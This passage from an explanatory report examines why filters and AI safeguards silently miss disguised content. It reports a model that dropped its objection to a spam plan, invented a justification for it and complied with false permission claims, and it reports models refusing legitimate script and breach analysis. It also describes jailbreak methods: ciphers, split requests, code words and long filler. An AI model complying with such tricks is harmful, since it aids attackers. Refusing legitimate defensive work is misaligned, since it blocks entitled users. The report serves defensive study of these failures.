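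The models' results also varied by language. On 800 Google Maps reviews in Chinese, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time with the basic instruction and 70% with the descriptions. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reached 81% with the same descriptions, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the instruction.

In *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, Geboers and Bösch (2025) studied far-right TikTok posts around the German state elections of September 2024. Supporters had turned some popular songs into signals for far-right slogans, and users can add a sound from someone else's video to their own with one click. If TikTok removes a sound, anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name. TikTok had also blocked searches for one far-right slogan, but sounds and accounts with that slogan in their names were still available.

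The researchers checked whether problematic posts later disappeared, but they couldn't tell how many TikTok had removed. The app shows only that a video is no longer available, whether TikTok removed it or the user deleted it. TikTok publishes records of its moderation decisions, but they don't identify the posts, so outsiders can't match a missing video with a decision.

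## Do AI safeguards recognise encoded or reworded requests?

A filter will probably miss an insult posted in base64, but most of the people it was meant to hurt can't read it either. An AI chatbot can often interpret a request that looks like gibberish to a person, because its language model has learned from a vast range of text, including many languages, slang, program code and simple ciphers.

Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but with far fewer examples, which cover fewer of these forms. The model may therefore refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in a cipher or a rare language. A jailbreak is a request written to make an AI model do what its safeguards should prevent.

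Wei and colleagues (2023) used the term "mismatched generalization" for jailbreaks that work because a model can read more kinds of text than its safety training covers. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues explain in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) that a model may become more vulnerable the more a request differs from the text in its safety training. The models that Wei and colleagues tested are now obsolete, so the jailbreak success rates they reported are mainly of historical interest.

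Current models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a Cisco test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks over several messages succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time, and the models ranked in a different order. These overall rates don't show how much encoding contributed, or whether the mismatch between what models can read and what safety training covers has shrunk since 2023. Safety training now covers more forms of request, but more capable models can also read more ciphers.

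### Three safeguards for one chatbot

A company can screen requests to a chatbot with a word list or regular expression, like the Amazon filter that would block "Bluebird". It can also rely on the refusals the chatbot learned in training. The third option is a guard model, a separate model that labels users' requests or the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models are often much smaller than the model they protect, and a company can update one without retraining the chatbot.

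| Safeguard | What it relies on | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word or regex filter | The characters in the text | Any spelling, encoding or wording outside the pattern |
| Trained refusals | The chatbot's own safety training | Forms that were rare in that training, and false claims about who is asking or why |
| Guard model | The guard's training examples | Unfamiliar encodings and styles, requests split into harmless-looking parts, and codes explained somewhere the guard doesn't look |

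A guard model can cause a kind of parsing discrepancy, because the guard and the chatbot interpret the request separately. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) point out in *Broken-Token* that the two may have different training data, so the chatbot can understand a cipher that the guard can't. They cite earlier research in which some disguises got past well-known guards every time.

Trained refusals avoid this problem because the same model reads the request and decides whether to answer. But that model has to learn to apply its refusals to requests in every form it can read.

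### A guard that learned the wrong letters

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) measures how much a guard depends on the exact changes in its training data. The guard takes Russian and English text and outputs one word, "safe" or "unsafe". It is small and fast, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The guard's training data included tens of thousands of messages that the developers had altered by scrambling capitals, adding symbols or swapping letters. They altered harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, the guard could have learned to treat all strange-looking text as unsafe.

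One alteration imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so each Cyrillic letter becomes the character on the same key. The developers mistakenly used slightly different conversions for training and testing. The training version turned five Cyrillic letters into punctuation marks, while the test version left them unchanged.

An early version of the guard, trained with the mismatched conversion, missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed this way. The developers corrected the conversion and adjusted the mix of altered examples, and the released version missed 12.5%. Oblakov and colleagues warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the two versions differed in other ways too.

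Another of their experiments supports the same explanation. When they removed all the keyboard examples from the training data of an earlier version of the guard, its miss rate on such requests rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. Training on other kinds of altered text did not make up for the missing examples.

The table shows how the released guard handled different versions of the same requests, about 345 harmful and 450 harmless.

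| Change to the request | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Added symbols | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols in place of some letters | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Informal rewording | 30.7% | 10.7% |

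Informal rewording caused by far the most misses. The developers had left it out of training, but they had also left out the versions in all lower case and all capitals, which the guard handled much better. Unlike a change of case, rewording replaces some of the words the guard has learned to associate with harm. Nobody has reported how well the guard would do if its training included informal rewording.

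Requests are not normalised before they reach the guard, and the table suggests that normalising them would help. Converting a request with random capitals to lower case makes it identical to the lower-case version of the same request, so misses on these requests should fall from 13.6% to 4.6%, and false alarms from 19.3% to 3.3%. Normalisation would not reduce errors on the informal rewordings.

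### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The developers had more trouble when they tried to reduce errors through training alone. The version just before the release missed only 6.1% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but flagged 35.8% of the harmless ones. Rebalancing the training data cut false alarms to 26.2% but roughly doubled misses to 12.5%.

They then added training data in six more rounds. In one, false alarms on the wrong keyboard layout fell from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so they didn't adopt that version. Reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other, and none of the changes they tried reduced both.

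One possible reason is that a guard that can't read a disguised message can judge it only by the disguise. If it treats the disguise as a sign of danger, it catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Oblakov and colleagues kept the guard the same size throughout, so they couldn't determine whether better data or a larger model would solve the problem.

Model size alone doesn't seem to be enough. A model with 32 billion parameters was considered for labelling the small guard's training examples. On a sample of difficult messages, it flagged 82.7% of the harmless ones typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while the small guard flagged 25.3%.

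Length can also hide a request. In a single trial, the developers buried a harmful request in about 80,000 tokens of filler, and the guard labeled it safe. (Tokens are the short pieces into which a language model divides text. They have nothing to do with the signed tokens that GitHub issues.)

### How other guards did on unseen requests

Oblakov and colleagues also gave the Russian requests to 14 guards from other developers. They have kept the requests private, so the other guards are unlikely to have trained on them. The test isn't neutral, because they make a competing guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and had used the same requests while developing it, so the results are more useful for comparing the other guards with each other than for judging HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

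| Guard | Missed, original requests | Missed, altered requests | Harmless flagged, altered requests | Typical time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 72 ms |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 4% | 53 ms |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 13% | 24% | 8% | 15 ms |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22% | 41% | 8% | 77 ms |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 38% | 16% | 24% | 86 ms |
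| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |

Eleven of the 14 safeguards missed more harmful requests after the alterations, and several missed about twice as many. Across all 14, the miss rate on altered requests ranged from 15% to 41%.

The three Llama Guard models were the exceptions, missing fewer altered requests than original ones. But Llama-Guard-4-12B also flagged 24% of harmless requests when they were altered, compared with 7% when they were not. The 7% figure comes from a larger set of harmless requests, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The model may have been reacting to strange text more than recognising the harmful requests.

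The developers had set aside 156 Russian jailbreaks and similar attacks, each with a chatbot's reply, to test their own guard on new material. They used this set only once, after finishing the guard. It missed 14 of the 156 requests (9%), similar to its earlier results. But it also flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% in the main development test.

Many of these replies continued a role-play the attacker had started, a style probably unfamiliar to the guard. The sample is small, but the increase is too large to be due to chance. A company that tests a guard only on familiar material could badly underestimate how many harmless answers it will block.

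### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan propose a filter that detects encoded text without decoding it. The filter uses the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens before the language model reads it.

Developers build a common type of tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text. Frequent words become single tokens. Enciphered words rarely or never occur in the collection, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

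The researchers demonstrate this with a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer divides the original into 128 tokens. If someone replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage still has 613 characters but now takes 294 tokens. The average number of characters per token is

original: 613 / 128 ≈ 4.8

enciphered: 613 / 294 ≈ 2.1

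For this tokenizer, the researchers set the threshold at 2.92 and flag any text with a lower average. The enciphered speech falls below the threshold, and the original is well above it. The filter adds almost no computation, because the chatbot has to tokenize every request anyway.

The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, each disguised in five ways: base64, binary code, a letter-shifting cipher, reversed text, and digits or symbols in place of letters. For each disguise, it correctly separated disguised prompts from ordinary ones 99.1% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the tokenizer. It worked even on texts of about three tokens.

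The researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, which usually makes results look slightly better than they are. A more serious concern is that real users also send part numbers, web addresses and program code, which may break into short tokens too. The false alarm rate could be higher for a company whose customers often send them.

A writer can also hide enciphered text among ordinary sentences, which raises the average. By the figures above, someone could add almost 600 characters of enciphered text, at 2.1 characters per token, to the original speech before the message's average dropped below 2.92. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking a small window of tokens at a time, and give an example in which checking five at a time reveals the encoded part of a message.

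Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the basic filter confuses them with encoded English. The researchers therefore run the text through a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which is older and was built mainly for English. It often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character of meaningless text. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so the decoded pieces total at least six characters, twice the length of the original. For English, encoded or not, the two lengths are the same. The filter can therefore recognise Chinese and Arabic and treat them separately, but the researchers didn't test it on enciphered versions of those languages.

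The filter detects unusual spelling, so fluent rewording in ordinary words gets past it. If each word in "the drawings from Tuesday" is one token, the phrase has 25 characters in four tokens, an average of 6.25 characters per token, which is even higher than the average for the speech.

A pattern-based rule that flags encoded messages can't determine whether they are harmful. A company must either block them all, including harmless ones such as a student's puzzle, or pass them to something that can read them.

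### Training a guard on disguised requests

Anthropic has tried to close the gap in coverage by training guard models on requests in many disguises. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. A language model writes examples of each category, and software then translates and paraphrases them and applies known jailbreak techniques. The disguised versions keep their original labels, which trains the guard to recognise forbidden requests in other forms.

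One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. A request written in an unfamiliar cipher may get past the first classifier, but the second may still block the answer if it is in plain English.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test an early version by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on most forbidden questions in a subject. It gave them ten questions and offered up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this version also refused many harmless requests.

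Anthropic then trained a more practical version and tested it on jailbreaks that it had kept out of the training data. The chatbot alone refused 14% of these attempts, and adding the classifiers raised that to over 95%. The classifiers also made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and use 23.7% more computing power.

### Requests in pieces and answers in code

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways past this design. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden question across a computer program so that each part looks harmless, then asks the chatbot to put the parts together. In the other, the attacker tells the chatbot to use harmless words for dangerous things, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". The second classifier read only the answer, so it did not see the explanation of what the harmless words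 stood for.

The team replaced the classifier for requests with one that reads the answer together with the request. If the request says to use the word "flavorings" for something else, the new classifier can take that instruction into account when it assesses a strange conversation about flavorings.

The new classifier cost more to run, so the team also looked for savings. The final system first applies a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a harm score from the numbers the chatbot's model produces internally as it processes text. Only exchanges with a suspicious score, about 5.5% of the total, go to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

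final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe uses the chatbot's own interpretation of the text, so it doesn't need to produce a separate one. This is similar to avoiding parsing discrepancies by using the recipient's parser. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, only slightly more than a classifier that takes far more compute to run. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone.

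Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 19 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 9 | 0.038% | 150% |
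| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The evidence for fewer jailbreaks is weaker because testers found so few with either system. They found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the final system were no better, testers would find an average of 3.7 in that many attempts. They would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also weaker because the team changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

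The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that drop came from changes other than the new design, since the team's rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the prize programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All these results concern weapons, and they don't show how well this approach would work for subjects where harmful and legitimate requests look more alike.

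Disguises can also make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two methods that split the questions up and disguised the answers. The large difference between the two methods suggests that an attacker could find one that lowers the score less.

### Do attackers use encoding?

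In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, examined logs that AI tools had left on the computers of people using them for crime and people looking for software flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the user just claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

Some users claimed to own the computers they were attacking, and others described the work as a security competition or said a company had invited them to look for flaws. Some changed the form of their requests. They split risky jobs across several sessions, and one group built a system that described its actions with neutral verbs. A cipher detector would have missed all of these requests because they used ordinary language.

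In one case, a man was sending test messages to millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The messages told people about changes to their accounts on his website. The AI model objected that many of them had never had an account there. When he replied that they were former users, the model dropped its objection and invented an explanation for the address list names that suggested they were not. It had recognised the plan from the start, so being better at reading disguised text would have made no difference.

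These logs are good evidence that attackers often don't need encoding, but they can't show how common encoding is. Talos could collect them only because the attackers had left them behind, and attackers who leave no logs may use more careful methods. Talos also gives no counts. The logs don't show how often a cipher would have worked either, because someone who succeeds with a plain claim of permission has no reason to try one.

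The people testing Anthropic's classifiers faced stricter safeguards, and some split requests and invented codes to get past them. Encoding will probably matter more as AI companies get better at stopping plain requests. But an attacker can also switch to a model with fewer safeguards, as one did in the Talos logs.

### Alarming words in ordinary code

A change of form can also make something look more dangerous than it is. In October, *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) described a case where this seems to have been deliberate. veritas studies fingerprinting scripts, which websites use to recognise visitors by small differences between their browsers. After collecting examples from 10,000 websites, veritas opened one and found functions named after calculations of lethal doses.

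Programmers can name functions whatever they like, and these names had nothing to do with fingerprinting. The script also contained a long string of invisible characters. Subtracting a fixed number from each character's code turned the string into readable text containing requests for help with weapons, malicious software and drugs. The text also mentioned the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which veritas thinks was an attempt to trigger the censorship in Chinese models.

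veritas suspected that the author wanted to stop people from using AI to work out what the script did. OpenAI's Astra model refused to analyse it, even though veritas had explained that the names were probably misleading. It refused again with a setting called Daybreak Blue. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 did the analysis, despite the references to Tiananmen.

This was an excess match, because the user wanted to understand a script and had no interest in weapons. A refusal could have kept the user from learning that the script also contained commands that looked malicious and would run only under certain conditions. The case covers one script and a few attempts, so it can't show how often the trick works. It also doesn't show whether Astra reacted to the function names, the invisible text or both.

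In August, Markovic (2026) reported in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* that Russian hackers had put a fake request about nuclear weapons into a malicious script to interfere with AI analysis.

Safeguards can block defenders even when nobody has planted anything. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a "safety penalty" for security teams, whose ordinary work involves attack code and stolen data. In July 2026, someone broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the company tried to analyse the evidence, its main AI model refused to help.

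An analyst who gets a refusal notices it and can try another model, as veritas did. Software that checks thousands of files overnight may not do the same. If it records a refusal as "nothing found", a few alarming words in a malicious file could be enough to get it through unnoticed.

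## How can silent failures be found or prevented?

A rule's log doesn't record the items the rule missed, so an administrator has to look for evidence elsewhere. The most direct way to find a failure is to test the rule with an item it should match.

### Sending a known example

A seeded test is a known example sent through a live rule to see whether the rule still catches it. After Bluebird became Kestrel, the administrator could have sent a harmless message about "the Kestrel designs" to an outside mailbox that the company owned. The message would have arrived, and the company would have discovered the problem that day. Waiting until the lack of matches looks suspicious is much slower, and can take years for a rule that rarely matches anything.

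One message is enough here because the rule misses everything that uses only the new name. If a rule misses only a share m of the items in a new form, the chance that n independent tests expose at least one miss is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a rule misses 10% of the cases it should catch, 29 independent tests on such cases have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of revealing at least one miss, but reaching the same chance takes 299 tests if the rule misses only 1%.

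The tests have to be independent. A pattern-based rule produces the same result for the same message every time, so sending one message 29 times counts as one test. The 29 messages should be a random sample of what staff write, because an administrator who invents them will probably vary only what the rule's author had already thought of.

The test message also has to take the same route as ordinary mail, because a copy of the rule on a test machine may still work after the live server has stopped passing messages to the real rule. Somebody then has to remove the test messages from the reviewers' queue. The main weakness of this method is that people can test only the forms they know about, so an administrator who has never heard of Kestrel won't write a test for it.

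### Testing 76,000 variants

Testers can reduce this weakness by generating many variants at once. Researchers did this with the software that DNA manufacturers use to check whether a laboratory's order would produce a dangerous protein. Most of this software compares the order with known dangerous sequences.

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested four of these programs in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team used AI to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Schneier writes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* that two programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most variants through. The suppliers of three programs then updated them, which significantly improved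 detection.

Reports differ on how well the updated programs did. Science News says they missed about 3% of variants, while eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average detection rate of 72%. The two figures probably cover different sets of variants. The 3% figure may leave out designs that were unlikely to fold into the same shape as the original protein, which the programs generally didn't flag. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

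Suppliers could hardly have found this gap by watching real orders. An executive at the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

In July, the team published a harder test of the same suppliers' software, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The patched or upgraded programs largely held up, but the team warned that better design tools could defeat any screening based on similarity to known sequences. Good results may therefore not hold for design tools developed after the test.

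### Reading what the rule let through

An administrator can also have someone read a random sample of the items that matched no rule. Unlike a seeded test, this can turn up a form that nobody at the company had thought of.

Suppose a reviewer reads 600 random unmatched messages and finds no violations. If 0.5% of all unmatched messages were violations, the chance of finding none would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%. When a sample contains no violations, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

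At the company in the earlier example, which sends a million messages a day, a rate below 0.5% could still mean up to 5,000 missed violations a day. If the rule catches 450 a day, its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. When half the senders in that example changed their wording, the rule missed 550 messages a day, or 0.055% of the mail. A sample of 600 would have contained none of them 72% of the time. The reviewer would have had to read about 5,400 messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

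Lawyers face the same problem when they use keywords to decide which documents to read before a trial. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, suggest reading 1,600 of the documents that the keywords excluded. If none are relevant, they put the upper limit on the share of excluded documents that are relevant at 0.23%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above. But they warn against treating a low percentage as proof of a good search. If 1% of a collection is relevant and a search finds nothing, only 1% of the excluded documents are relevant, even though recall is zero. Judging a search therefore requires comparing the estimated number of relevant documents it missed with the number it found.

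Blair and Maron measured 20% recall for keyword searches in 1985. Grossman and Cormack also cite later tests organised by NIST, in which search terms found an average of 57% of the relevant documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. According to the law firm Hunton, one US court ruled that it was reasonable to check for missed documents by sampling those that the agreed keywords had not matched. The other side would receive any relevant documents in the sample and could ask for more searches based on them.

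Social media companies use samples to estimate how much harmful content people see. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6%. This percentage covers only posts that Facebook removed, and the company acknowledged that it "doesn’t tell us what we are missing". To estimate what it misses, Facebook samples views of posts, including posts that nobody has detected or reported. A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one (Facebook, 2019). Sampling by views suits hate speech, which does more harm the more people see it, but it would work poorly for confidential mail, because a single reader at a competitor may be enough to cause the harm.

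The main cost is paying people to read the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses machine learning to choose the sample and a language model to label it. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta has also begun to use AI for this measurement. A model may miss the same coded words as the filter it is checking, so that the sample looks clean. People can miss them too, since a reviewer who doesn't know the name Kestrel may see nothing wrong with the message.

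### Comparing two detectors

If a company has two ways of finding violations, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one detector finds 300 messages and another finds 200, with 120 in common. The first detector found 120 of the second's 200, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all violations, the total is 300 / 0.6 = 500. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

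Together the detectors found 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different messages, so they missed about 120.

Biologists devised this method in the 19th century to count fish. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) derive a more exact version that also shows how uncertain the estimate is. For these figures, it gives an estimate of about 122 missed messages, with a standard deviation of 23.

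The calculation assumes that every violation is equally easy to find and that the detectors work independently. Two detectors that look for the same words break both assumptions. Suppose there are really 1,000 violations, and half of them use a new name that neither detector can match. The detectors still find 300 and 200 of the other half, with 120 in common, so the estimate is still 500. But they have missed 620 messages instead of 120, and their combined recall is 38%, not 76%. If the second detector is a copy of the first, they find the same messages, and the formula estimates zero misses.

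One of Webster and Kemp's examples has a similar limit. Two people searched just over 8,000 research papers for those relevant to a medical review. One found 177 and the other found 265, with 171 papers on both lists, which suggests that both missed only about four. The estimate covers only the papers they searched, so it doesn't count relevant papers outside that set.

Epidemiologists who estimate the number of cases of a disease from two sets of records have the same difficulty. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere. A case in one source is therefore more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. The review recommends using at least three sources but found only one study that did. A company gets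 a better estimate if its detectors use different evidence, such as the words in a message and the file attached to it. If it can't be sure that the detectors are independent, it should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Checking that the names still exist

An administrator can find some broken rules without sending or reading any messages. A program can compare the fields, names and permissions in every rule with a list of those that currently exist, and report any that are not on the list.

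Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) describes an error in Sigma, the public collection of rules that Uetz and colleagues tested. One rule used two fields that don't exist in Sysmon, the Microsoft logging program it was written for. Both fields were in an exception for harmless activity, so the error probably caused extra alerts. The same error in the rule's main condition would have stopped it from matching anything. Velociraptor's software checks the fields in each rule against the known fields and flags any it doesn't recognise.

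A rule can pass a check that its field exists even if that field is always empty. For example, Windows records the full text of each command in its security log only if an administrator has turned that setting on, so a rule that searches this text will never match on a computer where the setting is off. Elastic's *Is your SIEM actually ready?* describes a tool that compares rules with the data arriving. In one example, it reports that a log from AWS is missing and that 23 active rules depend on it. The tool also warns when more than 1% of incoming records fail to process, but it treats smaller losses as healthy, even though the lost records might be the important ones.

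Neither check would have flagged the Bluebird rule, which searched the text of messages for an ordinary word, because the text field still existed and any word is a valid search term. The company would also need a register of its project names, so that a program could report any rule that contains a retired name. A check also has to cover every rule, which AWS's tool for finding old billing permissions did not do.

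### Watching the count and repeating the tests

A sharp change in how often a rule matches is worth an automatic alert. The mail rule in the earlier example averages 900 matches a day and typically varies by about 30, so an administrator could set the alert at 810. A sudden fall to 450 would trigger it on the first day. If 2% of the remaining senders changed their wording each week, the count would fall below 810 in about the sixth week. The program would catch this gradual decline only if it compared the count with the original average. If it compared each week with the one before, it would miss the decline, because the daily count would never fall by more than 18 from one week to the next.

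An alert on a rule's match count can't show whether violations or recall has changed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a new moderation policy can also change a platform's count. If violations double while recall halves, the number of matches stays the same. And most security rules normally match nothing, so a failure wouldn't lower their counts.

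Rules often break when somebody renames or upgrades something, so a company can keep a set of tests and rerun them after each such change. But fixed test messages about "Bluebird" still pass after the project becomes Kestrel, so the program has to insert the current name into the tests, and someone has to record that name first. The company may also not know that anything has changed. The owners of the four AWS projects hadn't renamed or upgraded anything when GitHub's longer account numbers began to match their filters.

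### Refusing or reviewing unfamiliar forms

Testing and sampling find a failure only after it has started. A company can limit the damage in advance by refusing items that match no rule, as an allowlist does, or by holding them for review.

Holding unmatched mail for review delays harmless messages and makes reviewers read them. At one minute per message, a million messages a day would keep about 2,000 people busy full-time. Normalising text before the check slightly reduces the number of unfamiliar forms, but most unmatched mail is ordinary mail about something else. Review by default is practical only where a company can limit it to a small part of its traffic.

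Reviewers also make mistakes. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent reviewer to identify at most about 70% of the relevant documents. If the server holds 90% of leaks and the reviewers recognise 70% of those, they stop

0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the result would be 12%. Running commands in a sandbox avoids relying on human attention, but there is no equivalent for mail.

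### Treating a missing name as an error

A system can also refuse to accept a rule that refers to something that doesn't exist. Programming languages often do this, so a programmer who mistypes a function's name gets an error message instead of a program that quietly does nothing. The system has to repeat the check whenever a name disappears, because most rules are correct when people write them. Many databases go further and refuse to delete a record while other records refer to it. A company could similarly refuse to retire a project name until someone has updated every rule that uses it.

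This makes renaming slower, and an error at the wrong moment can cause harm. If a mail server rejects an outdated rule and starts without it, the company has less protection than before. The server should keep the last working version and alert the administrator. Error messages can also reveal information, which is why the developers of Multics dropped their check for misspelled user names.

The check can't help with names that the company doesn't control, such as those of web crawlers. It also passes a name that still exists but now belongs to somebody else, like a GitHub account name that a stranger has claimed. Rules that use permanent identifiers avoid the second problem.

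### Proving what a policy permits

For access rules, a program can sometimes check every possible request at once. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, which AWS built for this purpose. Some customers had been searching their policies for risky patterns, such as a wildcard that makes files public. Backes and colleagues call these checks helpful but unsound because they don't fully account for what the policy means. The checks are themselves pattern-based rules and have the same weakness.

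Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula about who is asking, what they want to do and which file or service they want to use. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the policy's allow rules and D₁, D₂ and so on are its deny rules, the policy grants a request when

(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

To check a policy, the customer writes a second one that sets the limit on what should be allowed. A program called a solver then searches for a request that the first policy grants and the second doesn't. It either finds one, which shows the customer what is wrong, or proves that none exists.

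In one example, the intended policy for a university exam lets students read the exam paper and lets teaching assistants read both the paper and the answers. Another policy lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Testing the second policy with requests for the answers from a student and a teaching assistant gives the right result both times. But the solver can find a request that only the second policy grants. Its deny rule mentions only students, so any member of the public can read the answers. AWS draws the same contrast between Zelkova and its older simulator, which tests individual requests.

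Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the policy language has no loops and can't express every computation. Some questions could still take impractically long in theory, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, a solver Amazon uses for access policies and several other purposes, now handles about a billion calls a day. AWS also designed a new policy language, described in *Cedar* (2024), to be easy to analyse.

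Somebody still has to state what the policy should and shouldn't permit. Most customers won't write a formal specification, so AWS also offers a tool that lists the outsiders who have access and lets the customer judge whether each one should. If the solver runs out of time, AWS treats the storage as public as a precaution, which can lock out legitimate users.

A proof's usefulness depends on the property it proves. Suppose the company whose deny rule covered the contractor's access to AWS's old billing permissions had asked Zelkova to prove that the contractor could never use a permission beginning with `aws-portal`. The proof would have remained correct after AWS renamed the permissions, while the contractor read the bills under the new names. A check of a stronger property, that the contractor can use only the services on a certain list, would have failed even before the renaming, because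 the contractor's general permission covers every name. That failure would have exposed the danger in time, but the company would have had to write the allowlist it had tried to avoid.

The proof also covers only the policy as written, not whether a server applies it. The server for AWS's AI assistants skipped the policy check when it failed to load its data.

### Repairing the Bluebird rule

The first company can rebuild its mail rule by first giving the project a permanent number, 4071, that it never reuses. A register lists all the project's current and former names under that number. The document system adds 4071 to a hidden label on each file in the project's folder, so the label stays the same when someone renames the project or the file.

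The server then holds an outgoing message in any of these cases:

- It has an attachment with the label 4071.
- It contains any name that the register lists under 4071.
- It comes from a member of the project team and is addressed to someone outside the company who isn't on an approved list.

In the third case, messages go to review by default, but only those from the people most likely to write about the project. Suppose the team's 20 members each send ten outside messages a day, and 160 of these 200 messages go to approved partners. Reviewers would then read the other 40, which would take about 40 minutes. If someone removes number 4071 from the register, the server keeps the last working version of the rule and reports an error.

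When the project's name changes to Kestrel, an administrator adds the new name to the register, and the server uses it from then on. Suppose staff write 40 messages about the project to unapproved outsiders that month. Of these, 24 have a labelled file attached, another ten mention Kestrel, and four of the remaining six come from the team. The server holds these 38, compared with none under the old rule. It misses the other two, which come from colleagues outside the team who describe the designs in their own words.

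If the administrator forgets to update the register, the server can't recognise the ten messages that mention Kestrel. But if eight of them come from the team, the default still holds those eight, bringing the total held to 36. The reviewers will then keep seeing an unfamiliar name in messages about familiar designs, and one of them can add it to the register. Under the old rule they had no chance to do this, because they saw only messages that contained "Bluebird".

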